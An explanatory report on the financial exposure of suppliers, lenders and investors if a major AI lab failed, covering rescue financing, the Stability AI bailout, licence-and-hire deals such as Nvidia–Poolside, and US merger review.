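CoreWeave has $99.4 billion of contracted revenue. Zitron puts its contract with OpenAI at $22.4 billion over five years, which would be at most 23% of the total. CoreWeave depends on OpenAI for more than that, because Microsoft and Google also rent capacity from it to serve OpenAI. Both would still have to pay CoreWeave if OpenAI failed, though they might not renew. Zitron estimates that Cerebras, a chip company, gets 50% to 70% of its revenue from OpenAI. Cerebras would have much more trouble than CoreWeave replacing that revenue.

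| Company | Contracted revenue | Estimated share from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677bn (September 2026) | 32% to 41%, based on figures to June |
| Oracle | $664bn (September 2026) | up to about 45% |
| CoreWeave | $99.4bn (spring 2026) | up to about 23% directly |

OpenAI has also committed to spend $138 billion with Amazon's cloud business, according to *What If OpenAI Blew Up?* (2026), a scenario paper from TS Imagine, which sells risk-management software. Anthropic's failure would hit SpaceX as well as many of the same suppliers, which are counting on $281 billion of minimum payments from Anthropic.

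Adding these commitments together would overstate the possible loss. When OpenAI pays Microsoft for capacity that Microsoft rents from CoreWeave, the total counts revenue from the same computers twice. The total also measures sales, without subtracting what a supplier that loses a customer would save on equipment it hasn't bought yet.

### Shares, loans against shares, and guarantees

Amazon put $50 billion into OpenAI's March 2026 round, and Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, put in $30 billion each. If OpenAI failed, they could lose all of it. But a company that bought shares with its own money owes nobody anything if the shares become worthless, so only its own shareholders bear the loss.

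Microsoft would have little to write off compared with the market value of its OpenAI stake. Each quarter, it deducts a share of OpenAI's losses from the value of the stake on its books. In June 2026, those books showed $12.0 billion for all the investments it treats this way. TS Imagine put Microsoft's stake at 27% in early 2026. Investors in the March round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before adding their own money, which made the stake worth about $197 billion. Microsoft's shareholders may have counted on much of that value even though it never appeared in the accounts.

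SoftBank is more exposed because, Zitron reports, it took out a $10 billion loan with its entire OpenAI holding as collateral. SoftBank has promised OpenAI about $60 billion over the 2025 and 2026 rounds, about six times the loan, so the lenders could probably avoid a loss in a down round. If OpenAI went bankrupt, shareholders would be paid last and the collateral could be worth nothing. SoftBank might then have to repay the loan by selling shares in its main asset, the chip designer Arm, which could lower Arm's share price.

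Nvidia has also promised to cover part of the loss on a data centre in Ohio that OpenAI has agreed to rent for 20 years. The developer is SB Energy, in which both SoftBank and OpenAI have invested. If OpenAI abandoned the lease, SB Energy would first look for another tenant at the same price, according to a press report that Zitron quotes. If it found none, it would try to sell the site, and Nvidia would pay the difference in value, up to $105 billion once the first phase is complete. The guarantee covers only finished data centres and does not cover OpenAI's rent.

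This protects the site's lenders at Nvidia's expense. Nvidia would have to pay the most when nobody wanted a large AI data centre, which is when it would also be selling fewer chips. Bankers call this wrong-way risk. Broadcom has a milder version of this risk because it has agreed to accept notes instead of cash for some of Anthropic's rent.

### What central banks have warned about

The Bank of England warned in December 2025 that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, and that outside finance, mostly debt, would cover about half. The more the industry borrows, the more likely it is that a fall in AI share prices will come with losses on loans.

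Much of this debt is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. Compute Law Blog reports that the head of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, has said private credit to the AI sector exceeds $200 billion and is growing. Banks would lose money on their own loans to data centres and, if the losses were large enough, on their loans to these funds. The funds disclose little, so a bank might not know how much of its money depends on one lab paying its rent.

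Share prices would react much faster than loans, and probably before any lab missed a payment. CoreWeave's shares fell on the day of the December report that OpenAI's sales were flat. Losses on shares would also be larger than losses on loans. A 10% fall in Microsoft's market value of about $3.8 trillion would cost its shareholders $380 billion, more than all of OpenAI's outstanding commitments to the company. The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2026 that a moderate fall in AI shares, combined with tighter financial conditions, would lower global growth by 0.4 percentage points.

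Both institutions were warning about a general fall in AI investment, not forecasting what would happen if a single lab failed. A lab's failure might cause such a fall, but it could also result from one.

### Could the losses be contained?

The main argument that the losses would be contained is that cloud providers could rent the lab's computers to someone else. In October 2026, Microsoft said that demand still exceeded supply. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described a "fungible fleet" of computers that Microsoft can move between customers and products. Oracle's management says it can reassign AI capacity within hours.

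There is some evidence that Microsoft could resell OpenAI's capacity to other customers. In two successive quarters, Microsoft freed up capacity by running its machines more efficiently and sold it almost at once. But AI spending was growing fast at the time, and replacing OpenAI would be a much bigger task. OpenAI's $10 billion equaled about 16% of Microsoft's quarterly cloud revenue. Nadella also credited some of the recent demand to OpenAI's newest models, so part of the demand that is supposed to replace OpenAI's might disappear along with OpenAI.

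In mid-2025, only 2.3% of North American data centre capacity was vacant, and customers had leased 73% of what was under construction, according to Compute Law Blog. In the telecoms crash of 2001, by contrast, about 95% of the newly laid fibre was unused, and some bondholders recovered only 20% of their money. But a data centre counts as leased even if its tenant can pay only by raising more money from investors, so vacancies could rise quickly if several labs got into trouble together.

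If one lab failed while its rivals still had funding, the damage could probably be contained. The rivals would want the chips, the hyperscalers could cover the gap, and the worst losses would fall on shareholders and a few companies such as CoreWeave and Cerebras. Containing the damage looks much harder if funding dries up for all the labs at once. Even then, lenders that financed buildings Microsoft rents should be repaid. Lenders to smaller cloud companies and to single sites without a guarantee would be much worse off, and Oracle would be somewhere in between.

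Better information about Oracle's contract with OpenAI would help show how serious the risk is. If OpenAI has to pay for the chips in advance, Oracle stands to lose far less than $300 billion. It would also help to know how much of the debt on AI data centres profitable companies have guaranteed, and how far chip prices can fall before lenders demand repayment.

The price of second-hand capacity matters most, and it may be tested in 2027, when Anthropic and SpaceXAI will be free to end their rental agreements. If Anthropic left and SpaceXAI quickly found new tenants at close to the old price, the argument that losses can be contained would be much stronger. If the chips stood idle or rented for half the old price, lenders would have good reason to worry about every other data centre that depends on a lab.

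## Who would put in emergency money, and on what terms?

A lab that can't cut its spending far enough needs money from someone who knows it is in trouble. Existing investors might provide it to protect their stakes, suppliers to keep a customer, and specialist funds to buy cheaply. All of them would want better terms than earlier investors got. The lab would probably start by selling shares at a lower price, since that option costs its owners least.

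### Selling shares at a lower price

In a down round, new investors get a larger part of the company for the same money. Suppose a lab needs $20 billion. The new investors would get 10% of the company if they valued it at $180 billion before their investment, but 25% if they valued it at $60 billion. The founders usually stay in control because the new investors hold a minority of the votes. But existing shareholders' percentages shrink, and employees' options to buy shares at the old price may become worthless. Some earlier investors may also have a right to extra shares as compensation, which would further reduce the founders' and staff's percentages.

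A lab valued as highly as OpenAI could sell shares at a very low price without giving up much of the company. At a quarter of its present $1.25 trillion valuation, OpenAI could raise the $40 billion it expects to burn in 2027 by selling about 11% of itself. Some investors seem to object to the price more than to the company. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that the two "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another", Dina reports. But if investors doubt that the lab will ever stop losing money, a lower price may not persuade them to invest again.

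Few companies that raise money do so in a down round. Down rounds made up 7.7% of the 162 venture financings that the law firm Cooley handled in the third quarter of 2026, according to its *Q3 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026). These figures leave out companies that found no investor.

A lab can also press its existing investors to contribute. Under a pay-to-play term, investors who don't put money into a new round lose some of their rights. Such terms appeared in 11.1% of the deals in Cooley's data, the highest share since the firm began publishing the figures in 2014.

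### A first claim on the sale price

Investors can also agree to a high valuation and protect themselves through the other terms of the deal. Venture investors normally buy preferred shares, which carry a liquidation preference, the right to take a fixed sum from the proceeds of a sale before founders and employees, who hold ordinary shares, get anything. In 97.5% of Cooley's deals, this sum was the amount the investor had paid, a "1x" preference. The investor usually has to choose between the fixed sum and its percentage of the sale price, so the preference matters only if the percentage would be worth less. An emergency investor can ask for two or three times the amount it paid, and for the right to collect it before earlier investors.

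Suppose a lab's earlier investors invested $30 billion with a 1x preference. The lab then runs short of cash, and a new investor puts in $10 billion for 20% of the company, with a 3x preference that ranks first. After that deal, the earlier investors own 40%, and the founders and employees own the other 40%.

| Sale price | Emergency investor | Earlier investors | Founders and employees |
|---|---|---|---|
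| $60bn | $30bn | $30bn | nothing |
| $80bn | $30bn | $30bn | $20bn |
| $90bn | $30bn | $30bn | $30bn |
| $150bn | $30bn | $60bn | $60bn |

If the company sells for $60 billion, the founders and employees get nothing for their 40% stake, even though the price is above the rescue's $50 billion valuation. They would have received $20 billion if the new investor had accepted a 1x liquidation preference.

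The preference also divides the owners over whether to sell. At sale prices between $60 billion and $90 billion, every extra dollar goes to the founders and employees, so the investors gain nothing by holding out for a better offer. Control of the board then matters a great deal.

That conflict is at the centre of a lawsuit over FanDuel, a fantasy sports company that merged with part of the bookmaker Paddy Power Betfair in 2018. FanDuel's preferred shareholders, led by the investment firms KKR and Shamrock, were entitled to the first $559 million, according to Axios' *FanDuel founders sue private equity firms for fraud* (2024). The offer document put the payment at about $465 million. This was less than the preference, so the founders and most employees got nothing, according to Legal Sports Report's *Documents Reveal FanDuel Founders, Most Employees Get $0*.

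Two years later, the preferred shareholders sold their stake for $4.2 billion, according to Front Office Sports' *FanDuel's PE Backers Fire Back at Founder's Legal Fight Over 2018 Sale*. The founders allege that the investment firms deliberately valued the company at exactly $559 million. Axios expected the firms to argue that FanDuel was in serious trouble, since federal law still banned sports betting in most states when they negotiated the merger. A court dismissed the case, but the founders won on appeal and refiled it in August 2024.

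### Loans that turn into shares

If the lab and its investors can't agree on a share price, a convertible loan lets them postpone setting one. The investor lends cash now and can later exchange the debt for shares, usually at a discount to the price in the next round. With a 20% discount, a $1 billion loan becomes shares worth $1.25 billion, and the other shareholders bear the cost. The lender normally has no votes before it converts. But the lender ranks ahead of all shareholders if the lab fails, and if the loan falls due before there is a new round, it can demand cash that the lab may not have.

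A lender that pays in instalments can stop when the borrower most needs the money. In October 2023, Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, agreed a convertible loan of just under $50 million with the chipmaker Intel, Fortune (2023) reported. Intel was also planning a supercomputer with Stability as its main customer. But according to Data Center Dynamics, Intel had paid only $20 million when Forbes investigated Stability the following spring, possibly because the startup was so unstable.

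### What a lab can pledge

If a borrower doesn't pay, a secured creditor has first claim on named assets, and unsecured creditors share whatever is left. Secured loans are therefore cheaper, and the founders keep their shares. In return, the lender may limit further borrowing, require a minimum cash balance and seize the pledged assets after a missed payment. Finding assets to pledge is the harder problem for a lab.

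Chips make good collateral because many companies can use them. But labs rent most of their chips, so they can't pledge them. In June 2026 Dina put OpenAI's spending on property and equipment at only $46 million a quarter. Chips also lose value. Rental prices for Nvidia's H100 have fallen 70% to 90% from their 2023 peak, according to Compute Law Blog.

A lab could pledge its customer contracts, but lenders would probably advance only part of their value. CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion in March 2026 against chips and contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). The loan was at most 45% of the contracts' value. At the same ratio, Anthropic could borrow less than $5 billion against the $10.8 billion of future revenue it had under contract in June. That is less than a month of its third-quarter sales,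 and the estimate is high because CoreWeave also pledged the chips.

A lender that took a lab's shares in other companies as collateral could easily value and sell them if they trade on a stock exchange. But the shares may be in the lab's own suppliers. OpenAI, for example, has invested in SB Energy, which is building a data centre for it. If OpenAI stopped paying its bills, its SB Energy shares would probably lose value just when the lender wanted to sell them.

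Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, may be a lab's most valuable asset, but they are very hard to borrow against. There is no regular market to set a price, and a buyer also needs suitable computers and people who understand the model. Above all, weights lose value as rivals release better models. A set of weights worth $16 billion that lost half its value every six months would be worth $1 billion after two years. A lender would need most of its money back within months, from a borrower that has run out of cash. The lender would also need to be sure of its legal rights over the weights.

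### Why loans against chips became common

In a typical chip loan, a special-purpose company borrows to buy chips and rents them to a customer under a multi-year contract. The rent repays the loan, and the lenders can take the chips if the rent stops. This lets a loss-making cloud company borrow based on its customer's finances instead of its own. CoreWeave's March loan was the first of this kind to get an investment-grade rating, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that worked on it.

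The interest rate depends on who has promised to pay and for how long. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) gives the interest rates on three CoreWeave loans in percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing. 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, an article on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, gives the figures for Anthropic's chips.

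| Loan in 2026 | Protection for lenders | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, $8.5bn, March | Chips and long contracts with Meta | SOFR + 2.25 points |
| CoreWeave, $3.1bn, May | Chips and customer contracts | SOFR + 4.5 points |
| CoreWeave, $2.6bn, August | Chips and contracts averaging about three years | SOFR + 5.5 points |
| Chips for Anthropic, $24bn, June | Chips, rent and Broadcom's guarantee | 5.75% |
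| Chips for Anthropic, $4.5bn, June | Chips and rent, no guarantee | 8.5% |

CoreWeave's August loan was expensive partly because it lasts about two years longer than the average customer contract backing it. If customers don't renew, the lenders are relying on someone else wanting the chips at a similar price.

The June financing was for chips that Anthropic would rent. If Anthropic stops paying, the special-purpose company sells the chips, and Broadcom covers any shortfall for most of the lenders. Without Broadcom's guarantee, the $24 billion portion would have cost at least $660 million more a year if lenders had charged the same 8.5%.

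In October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone lined up another $63 billion to buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment for Anthropic, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. The Chinese commentator 用钱之道 (2026) describes what appears to be the same deal in *Anthropic拿垃圾债评级，那OpenAI未来发债会是什么水平* and says $18 billion of it was unguaranteed and paid 10% interest. If so, the interest rate on unguaranteed financing for Anthropic's chips had risen by about 1.5 percentage points in four months.

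These deals are less useful in an emergency than their size suggests, because they pay for new chips and a lab in trouble needs cash for rent and salaries. The lab might also not qualify for an ordinary secured loan. CoreWeave's August loan, for example, requires the borrowing unit to bring in at least $1.35 for every dollar of debt payments. A lab that loses money before paying any interest couldn't meet that test.

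Another company could guarantee a lab's debts in return for shares. Google made a similar deal with TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that moved into AI data centres. Compute Law Blog reports that Google guaranteed the rent owed by TeraWulf's tenant and received rights to about 14% of TeraWulf's shares. TeraWulf raised $3.2 billion from bonds at 7.75% interest. Such a guarantor puts up no cash at first, but it could end up with a large stake in the lab and have to pay large debts on the lab's behalf.

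### Why a lab without a credit rating pays more

A credit rating is an agency's published judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay. Insurers and banks often have to stick to investment-grade debt, so an unrated lab has fewer possible lenders, and the rest must do their own research on a company with little history. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reports that bankers for both companies were pressing for investment-grade ratings in September 2026. They wanted BBB-, the lowest such grade, according to *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级* (鲍). Oracle, which is profitable, had fallen to that grade over the summer because of its debts.

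By November, markets expected Anthropic's bonds to be rated around BB, which is below investment grade. 用钱之道 attributes this to Anthropic's short history, lack of profits and roughly $900 billion of commitments. A high share price doesn't help much, because lenders get only their interest however well the company does. OpenAI has larger losses and would probably find it harder to get a good rating.

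Even a good rating doesn't guarantee cheap debt. The most expensive part of SpaceX's first bond issue paid 6.65%, but the most expensive part of the $40 billion it borrowed from private lenders in October cost up to 8.75%. *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX's debt* (Hoffman, 2026) attributes the difference to worries about AI. However, bonds and private loans aren't strictly comparable.

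### Concessions from suppliers and lenders

When nobody will lend, a lab can ask the companies it already owes for easier terms. A supplier can wait for its money, accept shares instead of cash, or give up part of the bill. It may also release the lab from future payments. Suppliers make these concessions if they expect to recover more by keeping the lab in business than by letting it go bankrupt. A supplier that accepts shares risks losing everything, since shareholders are paid after creditors, but it could gain considerable influence over the lab.

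Each supplier would prefer the others to make concessions. If Microsoft cut a lab's bills and Oracle didn't, the lab would in effect use part of the savings to pay Oracle. New investors can break the deadlock by refusing to put in cash until all the large suppliers agree to concessions.

Lenders have a stronger bargaining position, and may end up owning the company. In a debt-for-equity swap, they cancel what the lab owes them and take most of its shares. By then, the lenders may be funds that specialise in distressed debt, meaning claims on a company that may be unable to pay in full. Suppose such a fund buys $10 billion of a lab's debt for $4 billion and exchanges it for 80% of the company. It makes a profit if the lab is worth more than $5 billion. The fund also appoints the board and decides how much the old owners keep. But if a lender takes control before a bankruptcy and uses that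 control unfairly, a court can rank its claim below those of other creditors.

OpenAI had no debt in June 2026, so there was nothing for such a fund to buy. CoreWeave is a more likely target. Its bonds fell to distressed levels in October, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026).

### The rescue of Stability AI

Stability AI went through several of these stages in under two years. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, when the company was already behind on its payments to Amazon's cloud business. Weeks later, investors led by the funds Coatue and Lightspeed put in $101 million at a valuation of $1 billion, and Stability paid Amazon what it owed. According to *Inside the $1 billion love affair* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024), the company then tried to raise another large round,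 reportedly at a valuation of about $4 billion, but found no investors.

By October 2023, Stability was spending about $8 million a month, according to Fortune. It had earned $1.2 million in August and expected $3 million in November. It had underpaid Amazon for July and didn't plan to pay its $7 million August bill on time. It also owed $1 million to Google and $600,000 to CoreWeave.

That month, Coatue demanded that Mostaque resign and that Stability explore a sale. He refused, and Coatue couldn't remove him because he held most of the votes. He stayed until March 2024. By then the team behind Stable Diffusion had left, and some insiders thought Stability was unlikely to survive without a quick sale or a rescuer, according to The Decoder.

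In June 2024, a group of investors including Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, Coatue and Lightspeed rescued Stability AI with a reported $80 million (SiliconANGLE, *Stability AI appoints new CEO and closes funding round reportedly worth $80M*, 2024). Cloud providers and other suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of unpaid bills and $300 million of future obligations (Complete Music Update, 2024). Prem Akkaraju, who had run the visual effects studio Weta Digital, became chief executive and invested his own money.

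The Information called the Stability AI deal a bailout and expected it to shrink some existing investors' stakes. Munger, Tolles & Olson, the new investors' law firm, said the deal would bring "new leadership and control" (*Sean Parker and Prem Akkaraju Represented by MTO Corporate Team*, 2024). Bloomberg (2024) reported that Mostaque, who had owned at least 75% of the company, had given up his controlling shares by October.

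In December 2024 Akkaraju said Stability AI had a "clean balance sheet, no debt, nothing" and triple-digit growth, according to Fortune (2024). But its accounts for that month show £65.2 million of liabilities, £41.7 million more than its total assets, according to Endole's *Stability Ai Ltd*. The company had £19.1 million in cash and revenue of £43.9 million for the year. Liabilities can include items that Akkaraju might not call debt, such as customers' advance payments.

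Investors have kept supporting Stability AI. The advertising group WPP invested in 2025, and in August 2026 Stability AI (2026) announced another $76 million from investors including Electronic Arts and the three largest music companies. That brought the total raised under Akkaraju to $232 million, including convertible loans. A founder of Coatue has joined the board.

The rescue saved Stability, but the company no longer competes with the leading labs. It now makes tools for music, games and film, and contrasts itself with companies "building generalized AI". It employed 59 people at the end of 2024.

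### Would it work for a company a thousand times larger?

OpenAI's valuation is 1,250 times what Stability's was in 2022. A rescue a thousand times the size of Stability's would involve $80 billion of new money, $100 billion of forgiven bills and $300 billion of cancelled commitments.

Raising the new money might be the easier part. Stability's $80 million would have covered ten months of spending at its earlier rate, even with no revenue. Ten months of OpenAI's expected cash burn in 2027 would be about $33 billion, roughly a quarter of what it raised in March 2026. Investors have that much money, though they would be much less willing to invest it in an emergency.

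OpenAI would find it far harder to get concessions from its suppliers. Stability's suppliers reportedly gave up $5 for every dollar of new money. On the same terms, a $33 billion rescue of OpenAI would require suppliers to give up about $165 billion, or 22% of the computing it has committed to buy by 2030. Stability's debts to Amazon and Google were trivial to them, but Oracle has borrowed heavily to build for OpenAI and has to repay its own lenders.

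Suppliers might still agree if most of the relief came from cancelling orders they hadn't started to fulfil, provided other customers wanted the capacity.

OpenAI has a much larger business to rescue than Stability had, but its revenue covers a similar share of its costs. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had about 48 cents of revenue for each dollar of costs, excluding stock-based pay. Stability's expected revenue for November 2023 was about 38 cents per dollar of its monthly spending. Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs, so emergency money would last it longer.

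Stability's investors could also rescue it cheaply because they let it stop competing at the frontier. Keeping a large lab there would mean paying for new models every year without knowing whether the lab would ever cover its costs. The hyperscalers are best able to pay for that, and they could supply both the cash and the computers. A hyperscaler willing to spend that much might prefer to own the lab's technology or hire its people rather than hold a minority stake.

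## Who could buy a failing lab?

A company can buy a struggling lab outright, buy selected assets, or license its technology and hire its staff. The choice largely determines who is left with the lab's debts and computing contracts, so it affects the price as much as the quality of the models does.

### Three ways to sell a lab

A buyer can acquire the whole company by purchasing the shares from its investors, founders and staff, who divide the price according to their liquidation preferences. The lab still owes its existing debts. The buyer isn't legally responsible for them unless it guarantees them, but it risks losing the lab if the lab doesn't pay its bills. Some suppliers and customers may also have the right to cancel their contracts when the lab changes hands.

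If Microsoft bought OpenAI, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would become transfers within one group, so Microsoft would lose that revenue. It would also own a company with very large commitments to Oracle and Amazon, which both compete with Microsoft in cloud computing.

In an asset purchase, the buyer might take the models, the brand and the customer contracts, and leave the debts and unwanted computing contracts with the lab. The lab pays its creditors out of the sale price, and its investors share anything left over. But many contracts can't move to a new owner unless the other party agrees. If an insolvent lab sells its best assets too cheaply, creditors can ask a court to reverse the sale. Buying through a court-supervised bankruptcy reduces that risk.

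In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer pays for the right to use the lab's technology and offers jobs to its key people. The lab still exists and keeps its debts and contracts. Its investors usually get their money from the licence fee.

A buyer may be willing to pay more for part of a lab than for all of it. Suppose a lab's technology and staff are worth $50 billion to a buyer and its customers are worth $40 billion, but its computing contracts would cost the buyer $70 billion more than the capacity is worth. The whole company is then worth $20 billion to the buyer, while its assets without the contracts are worth $90 billion. The computing suppliers would object to a sale that excluded their contracts, because the lab would be selling the assets it needed to pay them.

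### The licence-and-hire deals so far

Microsoft made the first large AI deal of this kind in March 2024, with Inflection, the company behind the chatbot Pi. It hired almost the whole team, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and bought a non-exclusive licence, so Inflection could still license the same technology to others. Inflection and its shareholders agreed not to sue over the hiring, and Microsoft increased an existing credit line. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority describes these terms in its decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024).

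American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* reports that Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million for the licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue, and that Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. Microsoft told the CMA that it hadn't wanted to buy Inflection outright. It already had a chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for a second one or for Pi's users and trademark.

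| Deal | Date | Reported price | Who moved or received offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $650m | Almost all staff |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | Not announced | Founders and about 66% of staff |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | About $2.7bn | Founders and some researchers |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4bn | Chief executive and research staff |
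| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $17bn or $20bn | Chief executive, president and engineers |
| Nvidia and Poolside | August 2026 | $6bn | 109 staff, but not the founders |

Adept was developing AI agents and was valued at more than $1 billion. Character.AI ran a popular service for chatting with fictional characters, and Google rehired both its founders. Windsurf made a coding tool. Google took a non-exclusive license to its technology, according to Entrepreneur's *This AI Startup Just Received $900 Million From Nvidia*, and another coding company, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf a few days later. A lab could therefore be split, with one buyer taking the researchers and another the customers.

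Nvidia's deal with Groq shows how much a buyer will pay for a team and a licence, although Groq designs chips for running AI models and isn't a lab. US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) put the price at $20 billion in a letter to Nvidia, while Reuters has reported $17 billion. In August 2026, after its founder and many engineers had left, Groq raised money from investors including Nvidia, at a valuation of $3.5 billion.

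The Poolside deal is the closest example, because Poolside was a model developer that had failed to raise money. In late 2025 it had six weeks to find $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia chips. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster, according to a letter to investors described in TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*. Nvidia then agreed to pay $6 billion, or about $55 million for each person who got a job offer, for a non-exclusive licence to the software Poolside used to build its models.

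Nvidia also invested $1 billion in the rest of Poolside, at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money. Poolside plans to pass the $6 billion on to its investors by the end of 2027. The investors did well for backers of a company that could no longer afford to compete at the frontier, but they sold to one of the world's richest companies while it was still keen to spend. If AI funding had dried up everywhere, they would probably have got far less.

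These deals would be difficult to repeat with a lab as large as OpenAI. Investors put $122 billion into its March 2026 round alone, so a licence fee would have to be six times Groq's just to repay them. The lab's suppliers would also have a claim, and a company that can't pay its creditors generally can't hand a licence fee to its shareholders. A buyer that wanted protection from lawsuits might therefore need agreements with the largest suppliers as well as the shareholders.

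### Who has the money?

Nobody could buy OpenAI for cash at a price of $1.25 trillion. At the end of 2025, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each held very roughly $80 billion to $130 billion in cash and securities, and all of them are spending heavily on data centres. Microsoft's free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $74 billion a year. At that rate, Microsoft would need almost 17 years to save enough.

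A buyer could pay with its own shares instead. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI in early 2026. If it still does, the other 73% would cost $913 billion at the present valuation, or 24% of Microsoft's market value. If OpenAI's valuation fell by three-quarters, the same stake would cost $228 billion, or 6%. Microsoft's shareholders might accept that, but the company would also have to cover OpenAI's losses. The $40 billion OpenAI expects to burn in 2027 would take more than half of Microsoft's free cash flow.

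Microsoft has the strongest reasons to buy OpenAI, because the purchase would protect its stake, keep a customer and secure the models behind many of its products. But it already has rights to use those models, so it might not need to own the company. Microsoft's data centre leases also limit how much more it can safely take on.

Amazon is less likely to want all of OpenAI. It has a $50 billion investment and a large cloud contract to protect, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers. Buying Anthropic's main rival could damage that relationship. Google also has a stake in Anthropic. It already develops its own frontier models, so buying OpenAI would mainly bring it customers and researchers.

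Meta has fewer ties to either lab. It invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI in 2025, in a deal that brought Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to Meta to work on superintelligence. The deal suggests Meta will pay a lot for people without buying a whole company. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls most of the shareholder votes, so Meta could decide on a purchase quickly.

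Nvidia has committed roughly $27 billion to its three licence-and-hire deals, with Groq, Poolside and the chip networking company Enfabrica. It could afford much more, since its market value reached $5 trillion in October 2025. But if it owned a large lab, it would compete with the labs and cloud companies that buy its chips. It may also want less exposure to OpenAI, since it halved a $250 billion commitment to the company in August 2026. A collapse in AI spending would also reduce Nvidia's own sales just as labs became cheap.

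SoftBank is more likely to sell than to buy. It has borrowed against its OpenAI shares, so if they fell in value, it would have less money to rescue OpenAI.

Elon Musk has already tried to buy OpenAI. In February 2025, a group including his lab, xAI, bid $97.4 billion for control of it. The group's lawyer, Toberoff (2025), sent the offer to the board. Fortune's *‘OpenAI is not for sale’* (2025) reported that the board turned it down. The bid was less than the cash OpenAI held in September 2026.

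A lab can do without an outside buyer if its owner has another company that can fund it. Musk combined xAI with his rocket company SpaceX in early 2026, which gave the lab access to SpaceX's revenue and ability to borrow. OpenAI and Anthropic have no affiliated company that could rescue them this way.

### Why a buyer might wait

A buyer that expects a lab to run short of cash can wait for a lower price, but the lab loses value in the meantime as its researchers leave and its models fall behind. Another company might also buy it first.

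Suppose a lab is worth $200 billion to a buyer today and its owners want $180 billion. The buyer would gain $20 billion by buying now. If the lab loses 10% of its value each month, it will be worth about $106 billion in six months, but by then the owners will be desperate enough to accept $60 billion. The buyer would then gain about $46 billion. Waiting is therefore better if the buyer has more than about a 43% chance of still being able to buy the lab in six months.

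A failing lab's chance of finding a buyer quickly depends on how many other companies have money. If only one lab is in trouble, its rivals and the hyperscalers may all be interested, and a buyer that waits risks losing the lab to another bidder. If funding dries up across the industry, the few companies that can still pay have little reason to hurry.

Waiting may also let a buyer get the people without paying the lab. Researchers at a failing company will be looking for jobs, and the buyer can hire them one at a time. The buyer wouldn't get a licence, so it would have to keep them from using the lab's trade secrets. It might also miss the benefit of a team that already works together, which the CMA considered an important part of what Microsoft gained from Inflection.

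Suppliers that own a stake in a lab have another reason to wait, and might keep it going with cheaper computing or a loan before deciding whether to buy it. But this could cost them more in the end, because each month of support covers losses that a new owner might have stopped.

### Merger review in the United States

The federal government can ask a court to block a purchase of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition. Buyers must report most deals worth more than $133.9 million before completing them, according to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Department of Justice (DOJ) then has 30 days to decide whether to open an in-depth investigation, which can take many months.

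The DOJ and FTC still use their *Merger Guidelines* (2023), which date from the Biden administration. Under these guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if the combined company has more than 30% of a market and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises by more than 100 points. The index measures concentration by adding up the squares of every company's market share. If a company with 30% of a market buys one with 10%, the index rises by 600 points, because 40² − (30² + 10²) = 600. The companies can still try to show that the deal wouldn't reduce competition.

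A purchase of OpenAI by Google or Meta would probably trigger this presumption, depending on how the agencies defined the market. Microsoft and Amazon also develop models, but the agencies would focus more on whether either company might deny other labs computing capacity or charge them more for it. Nvidia would face the same question about chips. Warren and Blumenthal say it has about 90% of the market for high-end data centre graphics chips.

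Merger filing became easier in 2026 after a federal judge in Texas struck down the FTC's longer form, according to Crowell & Moring's *Recent Developments in U.S. Merger Enforcement* (2026). The dispute over the form wasn't settled by the summer, and Colorado and Washington now also require state filings for some deals, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). A shorter form saves time and legal fees, but the test for blocking a merger hasn't changed.

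Officials have become more suspicious of licence-and-hire deals. In January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was checking whether companies were using them to avoid merger review (Bloomberg, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026). In March, the FTC's top antitrust official said the deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting requirements (Koenig, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026). By June, the agency was asking the public whether its reporting rules properly captured such deals (MLex, 2026).

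The agencies may not need new rules. An existing regulation requires them to ignore any arrangement that companies use to avoid filing and to look at the substance of the deal. FTC commissioner Mark Meador pointed out in January that the agency can also examine unreported deals.

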